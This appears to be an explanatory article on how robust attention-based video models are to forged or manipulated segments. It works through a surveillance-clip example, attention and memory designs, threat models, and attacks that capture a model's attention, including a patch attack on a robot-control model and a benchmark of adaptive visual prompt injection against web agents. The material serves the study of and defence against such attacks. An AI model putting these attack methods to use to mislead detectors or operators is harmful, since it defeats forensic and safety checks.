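# Robustness of attention-based video models to forged or manipulated segments

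## Video models and the manipulations they face

A video model is a neural network that takes a sequence of frames and produces an output, such as the name of an action, the outline of a moving object, a judgement on whether the footage is genuine, or a written answer to a question. Many video models use attention, an operation that can combine information from any two frames, however far apart they are. Attention allows a model to connect a suitcase on a platform with the person who put it down ten minutes earlier. It also lets any segment, including a manipulated one, affect the model's representation of the whole video.

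A manipulated segment is any stretch of video that someone has altered, replaced, inserted or chosen in order to change a model's output. A forged segment is a manipulated segment whose content is false, such as a few seconds of deepfake inside a genuine recording. For example, suppose a surveillance camera above a storeroom door records five frames a second. A model receives a 20-second clip of 100 frames, in which a man is in view from frame 31 to frame 70. An attacker manipulates one second of it, frames 48 to 52. The camera's operator is using the model to find out whether anyone was at the door.

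### From frames to tokens

The transformer, a network design built around attention, works on a list of vectors called tokens. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of turning video into tokens. In one, the model cuts each frame into square patches and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce one token per patch. With patches 16 pixels on a side, a frame of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The storeroom clip then gives 19,600 tokens, 980 of them from the manipulated frames.

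The other way extends each patch through time, so that one token covers the same small square in several consecutive frames. Arnab and colleagues call this block a tubelet. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a video encoder trained on more than a million hours of footage, uses tubelets two frames deep. That halves the storeroom clip to 9,800 tokens, but it also means that one token can mix manipulated and genuine frames. If the frames pair off as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, the manipulated frames 48 to 52 fall in three of the fifty pairs, and frame 48 shares its tokens with the genuine frame 47. Manipulating five per cent of the frames therefore affects six per cent of the tokens.

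Video-language models, which answer in text, add further stages. In the layout that Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an encoder turns frames into features, a connector converts the features into vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model processes them together with the question. The connector often compresses the features too. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of features into one token and puts a written timestamp before each group of frames. At the resolution used in *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in vision-language models, two frames take up 220 tokens in a Qwen3 model, so the whole storeroom clip would take 11,000. An hour from the same camera would take nearly two million, which far exceeds the model's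 context of 256,000, so some information has to be discarded. Wu and colleagues warn that strong compression can remove brief events.

### Attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave attention the form that video models still use. From each token the model computes three vectors, each with its own learned matrix: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much the second contributes to the first, and the value is the content that it contributes. For a query q, keys k₁ to kₙ and values v₁ to vₙ, with d_k standing for the length of the key vectors, the weight on token i and the resulting output are

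$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

The first expression is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the same operation for all queries at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions in the vectors.

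Suppose a video has three frames with one token each. Let d_k be 4, let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the keys be (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Every dot product is 2, so every scaled score is 1 and each frame gets a weight of one third. Let each frame's value be 1 if a person is visible and 0 if not. If a person is visible in all three frames, the output is 1.

Suppose an attacker erases the person from the third frame. If this changes only the frame's value, to 0, the output falls to 0.67. If the frame's key also changes to (2, 1, 2, 1), its dot product with the query is 6 and its scaled score is 3. The exponentials are then 2.72, 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the output drops to 0.21. The two genuine frames are unchanged, but their combined weight falls from two thirds to about a fifth because the weights must add up to 1.

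Real models repeat this step with longer vectors, in several parallel "heads" (eight in the original transformer) and through many layers. After the first layer, tokens from genuine frames already carry some of the manipulated content. The operation does not account for where a token came from. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) notes that standard attention treats all tokens uniformly apart from their positions. Attention alone ignores order, as Arnab and colleagues note, so the model adds a position vector to every token. These vectors encode positions in the file the model receives, so if an attacker deletes five frames and saves the clip afresh, the later frames get earlier positions.

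The global context is the final vector or set of vectors that the model uses to represent the whole video. Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 19,600 tokens make about 384 million pairs per head and layer. Designers therefore split up the comparison or keep a reduced memory of earlier frames.

### Detecting a forgery and answering despite it

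When a segment may be manipulated, people want two conflicting things from a video model. A forensic examiner wants to learn that frames 48 to 52 are forged, and preferably where the forgery starts and stops, a task researchers call temporal forgery localisation. Those five frames in a hundred should therefore change the output a great deal. The storeroom's operator wants the right answer about the man at the door, who still appears in thirty-five untouched frames, so the same five frames should hardly change the output.

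Plain averaging helps the operator but can hide a forgery from the examiner. If a detector correctly scores the five forged frames at 1 and the other 95 at 0, the average for the clip is 0.05, low enough to pass as genuine under most thresholds. "Robustness" can refer to either aim, and results for one are weak evidence about the other. For instance, *MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) is presented as a test of robustness, but it measures detection, since models report only whether a video shows signs of tampering.

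Insensitivity to brief changes can also make a model miss real events. Suppose the man had been in view only from frame 48 to frame 52 in unedited footage. A model that discounts any odd second would miss him. If an attacker had replaced those five frames with an empty doorway, the clip would hold no evidence of the man. Even a robust model could not recover the answer, so only detecting the edit would help the operator.

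### What the attacker changes

One kind of attacker falsifies what happened during a short interval. The attacker can use a video generator to produce five frames in which the doorway is empty or the man has another face, then return to the genuine recording at frame 53. *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams* (Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu, 2026) uses test clips with a generated segment surrounded by authentic footage, and names surveillance as one realistic setting. *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the genuine surroundings make the false part more credible.

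Cruder edits need no generator. The attacker can drop the five frames, repeat five earlier ones, cover them with a black rectangle, or substitute a second of other footage. Repeating footage of an empty doorway, for example, can hide a theft. Dropping frames differs from the other edits because it removes information without giving the model any manipulated tokens, so it makes little sense to speak of the segment's attention weight.

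An attacker can also avoid false pixels by inserting an unaltered natural clip that has the desired effect on the model. The attacker may even play the clip on a phone held in front of the lens, so that the camera records the manipulation and the file is exactly what the camera produced. A detector trained to find the traces of video generators has no such traces to detect here. Substitution overlaps with this class, since the substituted second may be real footage. In a natural-clip attack, however, the attacker picks the clip for its influence on the model, whereas a person editing footage by hand may only want to hide something.

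The remaining class, bounded perturbations, keeps the scene as it is and alters the pixel values so slightly that people hardly notice. The limit on the alteration is written ε (epsilon). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the general definition of an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that lies within distance ε of the original x and that the model gets wrong. For images, a common choice of distance is the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 8/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attacker can choose it separately for every value, and a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, or 752,640 across five frames.

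In video, the budget also includes the number of frames the attacker may change. A perturbation of 8/255 on all 100 frames is a much stronger attack than the same perturbation on five, so a reported success rate means little without both figures. The attacker may compute a new perturbation for each video or use a universal one that works on many videos. A universal perturbation suits an attack on a live camera, where the attacker cannot know the next frames in advance.

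Carlini and colleagues call small-norm budgets "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend them because they are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that withstands perturbations of ε = 8/255 may still fail on an inserted clip, whose pixels can differ from the original by any amount.

### What the attacker knows

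A threat model describes the attackers a defence is meant to resist. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. In the storeroom example, the attacker benefits if the model answers that nobody was there, but not if it gets the colour of the man's coat wrong. The capabilities are the kinds of change described above and their budgets.

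A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error. The attacker changes the pixels accordingly, trims any total change that exceeds ε, and repeats. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and works by trial and error, submitting a clip, noting the answer and adjusting the clip. Some systems return probabilities to this attacker and others only a final answer, and some also limit the number of queries. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

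What an attacker knows about the defence is separate from what they know about the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that browse the web. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one fixed attack for each test case. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to weights or gradients and may query the defended agent for at most ten rounds.

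The storeroom example shows how much this changes a result. Suppose the operator installs an alarm that goes off whenever two neighbouring frames differ, by some measure, by more than a set threshold. In tests with crudely substituted frames, the alarm would catch every forgery, because the picture jumps at frame 48. An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid that jump. If the scene itself hardly moves, the attacker can shift the picture by just under one threshold per frame, reach a distance of almost three thresholds at frame 50, and return in time for frame 53 without setting off the alarm. The alarm still limits how far the five forged frames can stray from the real scene, but that is all the protection it gives against this attacker, and the tests with crude edits would not reveal this.

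Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not rely on keeping its threshold secret. They follow the principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for ciphers in the nineteenth century, that the attacker should be assumed to know the mechanism. A defence may still keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers for every clip would meet these conditions, but a fixed threshold probably would not, because an attacker with enough queries could find it by watching when the alarm goes off.

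A defence can make an attack fail without making the model robust. Some defences distort the gradients that white-box attackers rely on, so the standard attack fails even though the harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker who knows this can search for them another way. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker ignorant of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum".

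In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, although the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence needs an attack designed for it by hand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that language-model defences tested only on static benchmarks "should not be regarded as robust". Neither paper deals with video, but the reasoning does not depend on the type of input.

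*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a sound test of a defence, in which the attacker starts after the defence is fully specified, uses everything known about it, and is bound only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker starts again. The paper also recommends running many attacks and scoring the model against the most successful one for each input. If one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 clips and another fools it on 30 different clips, the model gets 70 right under either attack alone, but only 40 when the attacker can choose between them for each clip.

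## How attention and memory combine many frames into one representation

A manipulated segment affects a model's answer through the numbers the model computes from the segment's pixels, such as keys, novelty scores and object masks. How the model combines frames determines which of these numbers matter, how long the segment's content stays in the model, and whether a defender can remove it later.

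### Attention across space and time

The most direct design gives the transformer all the tokens of a clip and lets each attend to all the others. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) calls this joint space-time attention and compares it with schemes that need less computation, using a model named TimeSformer. The model takes eight frames of 196 patch tokens each, plus a classification token that corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the patch tokens layer by layer. The final vector of the classification token is the global context, which a small network uses to predict the action.

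Joint attention requires 8 × 196 + 1 = 1,569 comparisons per patch in each layer. Divided attention, which Bertasius and colleagues prefer, requires only 196 + 8 + 2 = 206, because each patch attends first to the patches at the same position in the other frames and then to the patches in its own frame. For the 100 frames of the storeroom clip, divided attention would reduce the count per patch from 19,601 to 298, and the total from about 384 million to 5.8 million. Joint attention ran out of GPU memory once the input reached 32 frames.

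Divided attention was also slightly more accurate than joint attention, though it has about 40 per cent more parameters. On Something-Something-V2, a benchmark where the order of events matters a great deal, divided attention scored 59.5 per cent, joint attention 58.5, and a version that compared patches only within each frame 36.6. On Kinetics-400, another action benchmark, the within-frame version scored 76.9 per cent, only 1.1 points below divided attention. A high score on Kinetics-400 is therefore weak evidence that a model connects its frames, and attacks tested only there may look less harmful than they would be on a task that depends on those connections.

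Even when attention is divided into temporal and spatial steps, a manipulated patch can affect the whole clip. Suppose an attacker covers the door handle in frame 50 with a black rectangle. In the temporal step, the patch at the same position in frame 20 takes in some information from the rectangle. In the spatial step, the other patches in frame 20 attend to that patch. After one layer, every token can carry a trace of the rectangle, although most receive it with a small weight.

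The factorised encoder, one of the ViViT variants that Arnab and colleagues tested, keeps frames separate for longer. One transformer processes each frame alone and produces a single vector for it, and a second transformer combines these vectors. The storeroom clip then needs 100 × 196² comparisons within frames and 100² between them, about 3.9 million in all. More importantly for robustness, 95 of the 100 frame vectors contain nothing from the manipulated frames when they reach the second transformer. A defender can inspect the vectors at this point or leave some out. Joint and divided attention give a defender no such opportunity after the first layer.

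ViViT's output comes from either a classification token or a plain average of all the final tokens. The 980 manipulated tokens make up a fixed 5 per cent of that average, and they also affect it indirectly through the genuine tokens that have absorbed information from them. With a classification token, no token has a fixed share. In all these variants, the designer chooses which tokens the model compares, while the video's content determines the queries, keys and values, and therefore every attention weight.

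### Attention pooling

A forgery detector has to combine features from many frames, and often many faces, into one verdict. In *Face Forensics in the Wild*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a detector for videos of several people in which only some of the faces have been swapped. They trained it with only one label per video, genuine or fake, so it had to learn which faces should determine the verdict without labels for individual faces.

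Software first finds the faces and follows each through the video, which gives K face tracks. An image network turns every face crop into 2,048 numbers. Further layers combine these features across time within a track, and max-pooling then reduces the track to one vector, Y_k, by keeping the largest value at each of the 2,048 positions. Finally, attention pooling combines the tracks into one vector O for the whole video:

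$$O=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k Y_k, \qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\{w^\top\tanh(W^\top Y_k)\}}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\exp\{w^\top\tanh(W^\top Y_{k'})\}} .$$

The matrix W and the vector w are learned, and the function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The fixed vector w replaces the query, so each track's score depends only on its own content, and the tracks do not attend to one another. As before, a softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so raising one track's score lowers the weights of the others.

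Zhou and colleagues treat a track as forged if its weight exceeds 0.75. Because the weights add up to 1, at most one track per video can pass. If two of three tracks are forged and score 2, and the genuine one scores 0, each forged track gets a weight of 0.47 and neither passes. A person who appears alone always gets a weight of 1, whether or not the face is genuine. The weight therefore ranks the faces within a video and cannot serve as the probability that a given face is fake.

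Zhou and colleagues try to concentrate attention on a few faces by penalising the sum of the absolute weights, and report that this raises localisation precision from 28.5 to 30.8 per cent. But weights computed with the formula above always sum to 1, so the penalty would be constant and could not influence training. Either the implementation differs from the printed formula or the gain has another cause.

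The benefit of attention pooling itself is clearer. On a test set with equal numbers of genuine and fake videos, the detector classified 69.4 per cent correctly with attention, 67.3 per cent with max-pooling over the tracks, and 64.7 per cent with plain averaging. Averaging would be expected to do worst when most faces in a fake video are real. Even with attention, the detector misclassified almost a third of the videos.

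The storeroom clip has only one face track, from frame 31 to frame 70, so a forged second in the middle affects the representation mainly through the max-pooling inside that track. Each of the 2,048 values comes from a single time step, and the five forged frames may supply many of them or none. If the forged face looks different enough, the tracking software may split the man's track into three, covering frames 31 to 47, 48 to 52 and 53 to 70. The attention weight would then be divided between the forged track and the two genuine ones.

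### A running average of fixed size

Attention pooling can't combine tracks until it has all of them, but software that follows an object through live footage must produce a result for each frame as it arrives. In video object segmentation, a person outlines an object in the first frame and the model outlines it in all later ones. The earlier space-time memory network stored keys and values for every location in past frames, so its memory use grew with the video's length. *Fast Video Object Segmentation using the Global Context Module* (Li, Shen and Shan, 2020) replaced this store with one fixed-size matrix.

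After each frame, an encoder receives the picture together with the object's outline, or mask, and computes features X_t. From these the module derives 128 key maps and a value vector of 512 numbers for each location. Each key map holds one number per location, and the module uses these numbers as weights to add up the value vectors. The result is 128 summary vectors, which together form the frame's context matrix C_t. The module then updates the global context G_t, and the next frame reads from it:

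$$C_t=k(X_t)^\top v(X_t), \qquad G_t=\frac{t-1}{t}\,G_{t-1}+\frac{1}{t}\,C_t, \qquad D_{t}=q(X_{t})\,G_{t-1}.$$

Here k, v and q stand for the layers that compute keys, values and queries. In the read step, the model computes 128 weights for each location in the current frame, one for each summary vector, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors. For a location that shows part of a person, the largest weights can fall on the vectors that summarise faces and bodies. A decoder combines these sums with the frame's features to produce the new mask, which goes back into the encoder for the next update.

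This read step takes about 1 MB of memory at any point in the video, while the older network needs 394 MB for the same step after 100 frames. With a matrix four times as large, the J&F score on the DAVIS 2016 benchmark fell from 86.6 to 86.1. J&F measures segmentation quality from 0 to 100 by averaging region overlap and contour accuracy.

The update formula gives every frame the same weight, 1/t, whatever it shows. Suppose the storeroom's operator outlines the man in frame 31 and the module follows him from there. After frame 52, the manipulated second accounts for five of the 22 frames processed, or 23 per cent of the average. Its share falls to 12.5 per cent by frame 70 but never reaches zero. If the attacker had manipulated frames 32 to 36 instead, the share would have been 83 per cent when the module reached frame 37. An attack therefore has more effect when it comes near the start of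 the video, and it most affects the frames right after it.

Frames with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because the module does not normalise the key maps and a frame that produces larger keys or values adds a larger matrix to the average. A frame's content also affects the representation through the mask. If the model outlines a shelf instead of the man in frame 48, it stores the shelf's features as those of the man.

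Li and colleagues argue that the module can represent as much as the space-time memory network. The space-time memory network keeps a separate entry for each frame, so a defender can later delete frames 48 to 52. The module merges frames into a running average, and the defender can subtract those five only with saved copies of their context matrices. Meta's later segmentation model, SAM 2, also stores frames separately in its memory bank, but only a limited number of them.

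### Memories condensed from past segments

A model can keep a selection of tokens instead of every token or a single average. *Memory Consolidation Enables Long-Context Video Understanding* (Balažević, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does this, MC-ViT, which starts from a pretrained ViViT encoder. MC-ViT cuts the video into 16-frame segments and processes them in order. In each layer, the current segment's tokens attend to one another and to a memory of earlier segments. The model then condenses the segment's activations (the vectors its layers compute) into K memory vectors and appends them to the memory. The final representation of the video is the list of all segment representations.

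In the standard setting K is 128, a sixteenth of the 2,048 tokens in a segment. Balažević and colleagues tested three ways of condensing them:

- Random choice keeps 128 activations at random.
- Coreset selection repeatedly adds the activation that lies farthest from those it has already kept.
- K-means clustering sorts the activations into 128 groups and keeps the average of each.

On Diving48, a benchmark of competitive dives, k-means and coreset selection performed about equally well. Both beat a model with joint attention over the whole video, and even random selection did. Balažević and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of algorithm.

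That conclusion holds for ordinary footage, but the three rules can give quite different results when a segment has been manipulated. Suppose a segment yields 16 tokens, each a single number. Fourteen genuine tokens lie evenly between 0 and 1, two manipulated ones lie at 5 and 9, and the memory has room for four. Random choice gives the manipulated tokens half a slot on average, which matches their one-eighth share of the tokens. Coreset selection, if it starts from the token at 0, adds 9, then 5, then 1, so the manipulated tokens fill half the memory. K-means usually groups the two manipulated tokens and stores their average, 7, which fills a quarter of the memory because each average takes one slot, however many tokens it combines.

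The video's content thus determines how far apart the activations are, and two of the three rules give more memory space to activations that are farther apart. This helps the forensic examiner but works against the storeroom's operator.

The effect of a manipulation also depends on the order in which the model processes segments. In the storeroom clip, frame 48 is the last of the third segment and frames 49 to 52 open the fourth. The first two segments are complete by then, so the manipulation cannot change their representations. Every later segment attends to memories of the manipulated frames, and some of that information goes back into the memory with the segment's own activations.

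In this basic form, the memory grows by 128 vectors per segment and layer. Balažević and colleagues also tried two versions with a fixed limit, one that kept only the most recent segments and one that kept a random sample from the whole past. With room for 1,024 vectors, the recent segments gave 81.5 per cent accuracy on Diving48 and the random sample gave 84.8. With room for 2,560 or more, both reached 87.8. Keeping only recent segments guarantees that a manipulated one leaves the memory after a set time, but it is less accurate than random sampling when the memory is small. It also doesn't remove traces that later segments have already absorbed.

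### Writing, updating, evicting and reading

Most current systems for long or live video make such choices continuously. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generators, divides memory into five operations, which are writing new information, reading it, updating the stored state, managing limited capacity, and using what was read in the model's next step. The same operations apply to models that answer questions about video. According to *StreamEMS* (2026), most work on streaming video builds an external memory of this kind, and many methods use visual similarity to decide what to drop or merge when writing to it. Other systems apply similar rules to the KV cache, the keys and values that a language model keeps from earlier tokens.

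*KeyRec* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and the University of Virginia, adds a memory to an existing video-language model without further training. The memory has a recent cache and an event bank, and the paper gives an equation for each of its rules. The recent cache holds the latest tokens regardless of what they show, and new tokens replace the oldest. The event bank holds up to K past events. For each event, it stores at most m tokens, their times, a utility score and a summary vector r_k, called a route.

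**Writing.** For every token h of a new frame, KeyRec computes its novelty, which is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to any stored route:

$$\nu = 1-\max_k \cos(h, r_k).$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and is 1 when their directions match. If the storeroom doorway looks as it did a second ago, with a similarity of 0.95, its tokens get a novelty score of 0.05. A substituted picture of a street might have a similarity of 0.3 and score 0.7. The m most novel tokens form a candidate event, and their average novelty becomes its utility. When the bank is empty, every token scores 1, so the first event in the video is stored with a utility of 1, which few later events are likely to match.

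*MemEvo* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose and refine memory rules through repeated experiments. The winning program saves a frame in detail when the distribution of its colours (its colour histogram) changes by more than a set amount, or when 16 seconds have passed since the last saved frame. It also condenses every eight frames into a short text and some pooled visual tokens. A face swap that barely alters the colours would not trigger the histogram rule, but a timed save or the text summary might still record it.

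*StreamFlow* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects content before the visual encoder processes it. The system takes frames in groups of four and keeps the first whole. From each of the other three, it keeps only the patches whose pixels differ most from the first frame, which in the tests meant half of each frame. A manipulated first frame therefore survives intact and also becomes the reference for choosing patches from the next three.

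To update its memory, KeyRec merges a candidate event with the most similar stored event if the similarity of their routes exceeds a threshold and the two are close together in time. Otherwise it adds the candidate as a new event. A merged event gets a blended route and an evenly spaced selection of the combined tokens, and it keeps the higher of the two utility scores. Chen and colleagues chose the higher score so that repetitive frames would not dilute a brief, distinctive change, and this protects a second of manipulated footage in the same way.

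*Event-VStream* (2026) describes a simpler rule that compares a new event only with the latest entry in memory. If the two are similar enough, the entry is replaced with (1 − λ) times the old vector plus λ times the new one. If λ were 0.2, five merges would reduce the weight of the original content to 0.8⁵, or about a third. A manipulated event therefore fades when similar events follow it, but keeps its own entry when it resembles nothing around it.

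**Evicting.** When the bank exceeds K events, KeyRec removes the one with the lowest sum of utility and λ times the distance in time to its nearest neighbour. This λ is a fixed constant unrelated to the one above. An event lasts longer if it looked unusual when it arrived or if it is the only stored event from a quiet stretch of the video. An event's content determines its utility, and an attacker can influence the distance by choosing when the event occurs.

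StreamFlow's long-term memory holds up to 96 groups of frames. When it is full, the system merges the two neighbouring groups whose opening frames look most alike. *WAT* (2026) also evicts redundant content to keep the memory varied. These rules suit footage where most repeated content is unimportant, but they keep distinctive content longer without checking whether it is genuine. *LiveStarPro* (2026) moves evicted history into a searchable bank instead of deleting it, so the system can retrieve it to answer a later question.

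When a question arrives, KeyRec gives the language model only the text of the question and a description of the two memories, and the model chooses one of five splits between recent tokens and past events. The video cannot influence this choice. For some splits, KeyRec then retrieves the events whose routes best match the question, so an event's appearance affects its chance of retrieval. For splits that favour the distant past, it picks events at even intervals instead, so the video's content affects the selection only through which events are still in memory.

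MemEvo ranks its saved frames and summaries by similarity to the question and retrieves at most eight frames and four summaries. StreamFlow can also retrieve from long-term memory while the model writes its answer. It measures the share of attention the model gives to visual tokens, averaged over all layers and heads, and fetches four groups when that share drops below 0.1.

These memories perform well on unaltered video, especially for questions about the present. With Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, KeyRec passed on about a tenth of the visual tokens and scored 66.5 per cent on StreamingBench, a test of live-video questions, compared with 63.7 per cent for the same model with all the tokens. On LongVideoBench, which asks about complete long videos, KeyRec lowered accuracy from 49.1 to 45.8 per cent. It beat the competing compression methods in 13 of 15 settings. However, it stored about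 twice as many tokens as it passed on, while its competitors stored only what they used. MemEvo raised the StreamingBench score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 75.7 to 81.4 on real-time questions, but lowered its score on counting from 51.1 to 45.5.

The table sets out what each design keeps and the quantities that govern it.

| Design | What it keeps | For how long | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or divided attention | All tokens of the clip | Until the model has processed the clip | Match between queries and keys |
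| Attention pooling | One vector per face track, then one per video | Until the verdict | Learned score of each track, relative to the others |
| Global Context Module | One matrix of 128 × 512 numbers | The whole video, with each frame's weight falling as 1/t | Number of frames so far, size of keys and values, predicted mask |
| MC-ViT | 128 vectors per segment and layer | The whole video, or a limited window in the capped versions | Distances between activations, or chance |
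| KeyRec | Recent tokens and up to K past events | Recent tokens until newer ones replace them; events until eviction | Arrival time, novelty, similarity and spacing in time |
| MemEvo | Four recent frames, up to 64 saved frames, condensed summaries | Saved frames until eviction; summaries merge with age | Colour change, elapsed time and fixed capacities |
| StreamFlow | Up to 32 recent frames and 96 older groups | Older groups until they merge with a neighbour | Pixel change and similarity of neighbouring groups |

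## How far one segment can shift the combined representation

Suppose a model represents a video as a weighted average of its frames' features. If the manipulated frames have total weight w and weighted average feature m, and the genuine frames have weighted average feature g, the combined representation is (1 − w)g + wm. The manipulation therefore shifts the representation away from g by w(m − g), and an attacker can try to increase either the weight w or the difference between m and g.

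### The weight of a manipulated segment

Let the attacker manipulate n of the N frames. Under plain averaging their combined weight is n/N. Under attention it depends on the scores that go into the softmax. Suppose that, for a given query, every genuine frame scores c and every manipulated frame scores c + s. A genuine frame adds e^c to the softmax's denominator and a manipulated frame adds e^c·e^s. The factor e^c cancels, which leaves

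$$w=\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+N-n}.$$

If the scores vary within each group, the formula still holds, with s as the difference between the logarithms of the two groups' average exponentials. For the storeroom clip, with 5 manipulated frames in 100, it gives these weights:

| Score advantage s | Weight of the five frames |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.3% |
| 0 (plain averaging) | 5% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
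| 5 | 89% |

The five frames reach half the total weight when s equals ln((N − n)/n), which is 2.9 here. In an hour of footage from the same camera, or 18,000 frames, they would need an s of 8.2. Each doubling of the genuine footage adds only about 0.7 to the score the attacker needs, so added length protects much less under attention than under plain averaging, which quickly dilutes a segment. The row for −3 matters to the forensic examiner because it shows that a forged segment with unusually low scores contributes almost nothing to the global context.

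Measurements in *DRIFT* (2026) suggest how large s can get in an attack. The attack puts a printed-looking patch in the camera view of π0, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The patch covers 3.5 per cent of the 256 visual tokens. In the clean view, that region received 1.7 per cent of the attention from the word "bowl", which named the object the robot was supposed to grasp. With the patch in place, it received 28 to 33 per cent during the first three steps of a failed attempt. Solving the formula for s gives 2.4 to 2.6. The attention percentages are averages over layers and heads, so some heads may have shifted much further.

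### What normalisation bounds

The score q·k/√d_k depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them. Transformers usually normalise a token's features before attention, which limits the length of the vector entering the layer, but the learned matrices then stretch it again. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured the largest stretch that the combined query and key matrices can produce. In the first layer of ViT-B, an image transformer, it was about 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. In DeiT-B, a related model, it reached 175.

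Normalising the keys after this step gives a firmer limit. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) sets every key's length to 1 and leaves the queries unchanged. A token can no longer "steal attention globally" by having a long key. Its rank among the other tokens depends only on direction, and the query's length determines how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. But two keys of length 1 can still differ in score by up to twice the query's length, because *QUEST* also drops the division by √d_k. A query of length 2.5 therefore allows s = 5, which gives a weight of 89 per cent.

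The measured gain from normalising the keys is small. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated gradient attack described earlier, a small image transformer classified 45.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with normalised keys and 43.7 per cent without. Under a stronger combination of attacks, the figures were 27.3 and 26.6 per cent.

If a designer also normalises the queries and multiplies the scores by a fixed constant C, s can't exceed 2C. This bounds the weight, but it also limits how sharply any query can concentrate its attention. *PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection in images, argues that attention spread over many tokens is harder to shift than attention concentrated on a few. This fits the formula, since a smaller s brings the result closer to a plain average.

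These limits do not apply to the values. Normalising the values as well would keep m and g within a distance of 2 of each other, so the shift could not exceed 2w. With plain averaging and five manipulated frames in 100, the shift would be at most 0.1. Whether a shift of 0.1 changes the answer depends on how close the genuine context lies to the boundary between two answers, and the attacker can choose the direction of the shift.

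### A patch that captures most queries

Lovisotto and colleagues worked with still images, where one manipulated patch among 196 is comparable to one manipulated frame among many. All queries share the same keys, so changing one patch changes its key for every query. In a simplified simulation, the researchers looked for the smallest change that gave one key a weight of 0.99 or more for at least 95 per cent of queries. The attack became easier with larger values in the query and key matrices, longer vectors and inputs whose average was further from zero. When the average is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so a single key that moves towards the queries can become the best match for nearly all of them. Normalisation layers do not prevent this, because they usually include a learned shift that moves the average away from zero again.

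Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. In trained models, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, because the softmax had saturated. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second objective, which uses the scores before the softmax:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_{j i^*}.$$

Here B_{ji*} is the score between query j and the key of the patch, i*. The attacker raises this average across the model's heads and layers while also trying to cause a wrong answer. One version raises only the score for the classification token's query. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each model still classified correctly with a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner.

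| Model | Share of image covered | Clean | Ordinary patch attack | With the classification-token objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet50, without attention | 0.5% | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

The ordinary attack had already defeated ViT-B, so these figures do not show that captured attention caused most of the damage. The evidence from DETR, an object detector, is stronger. On 100 images, a patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image reduced one version's detection score from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary objective, and to 2.1 when the attack only redirected attention in the first layer and ignored the output. The score excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the image. A manipulated second of video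 might hide a person in other frames in the same way.

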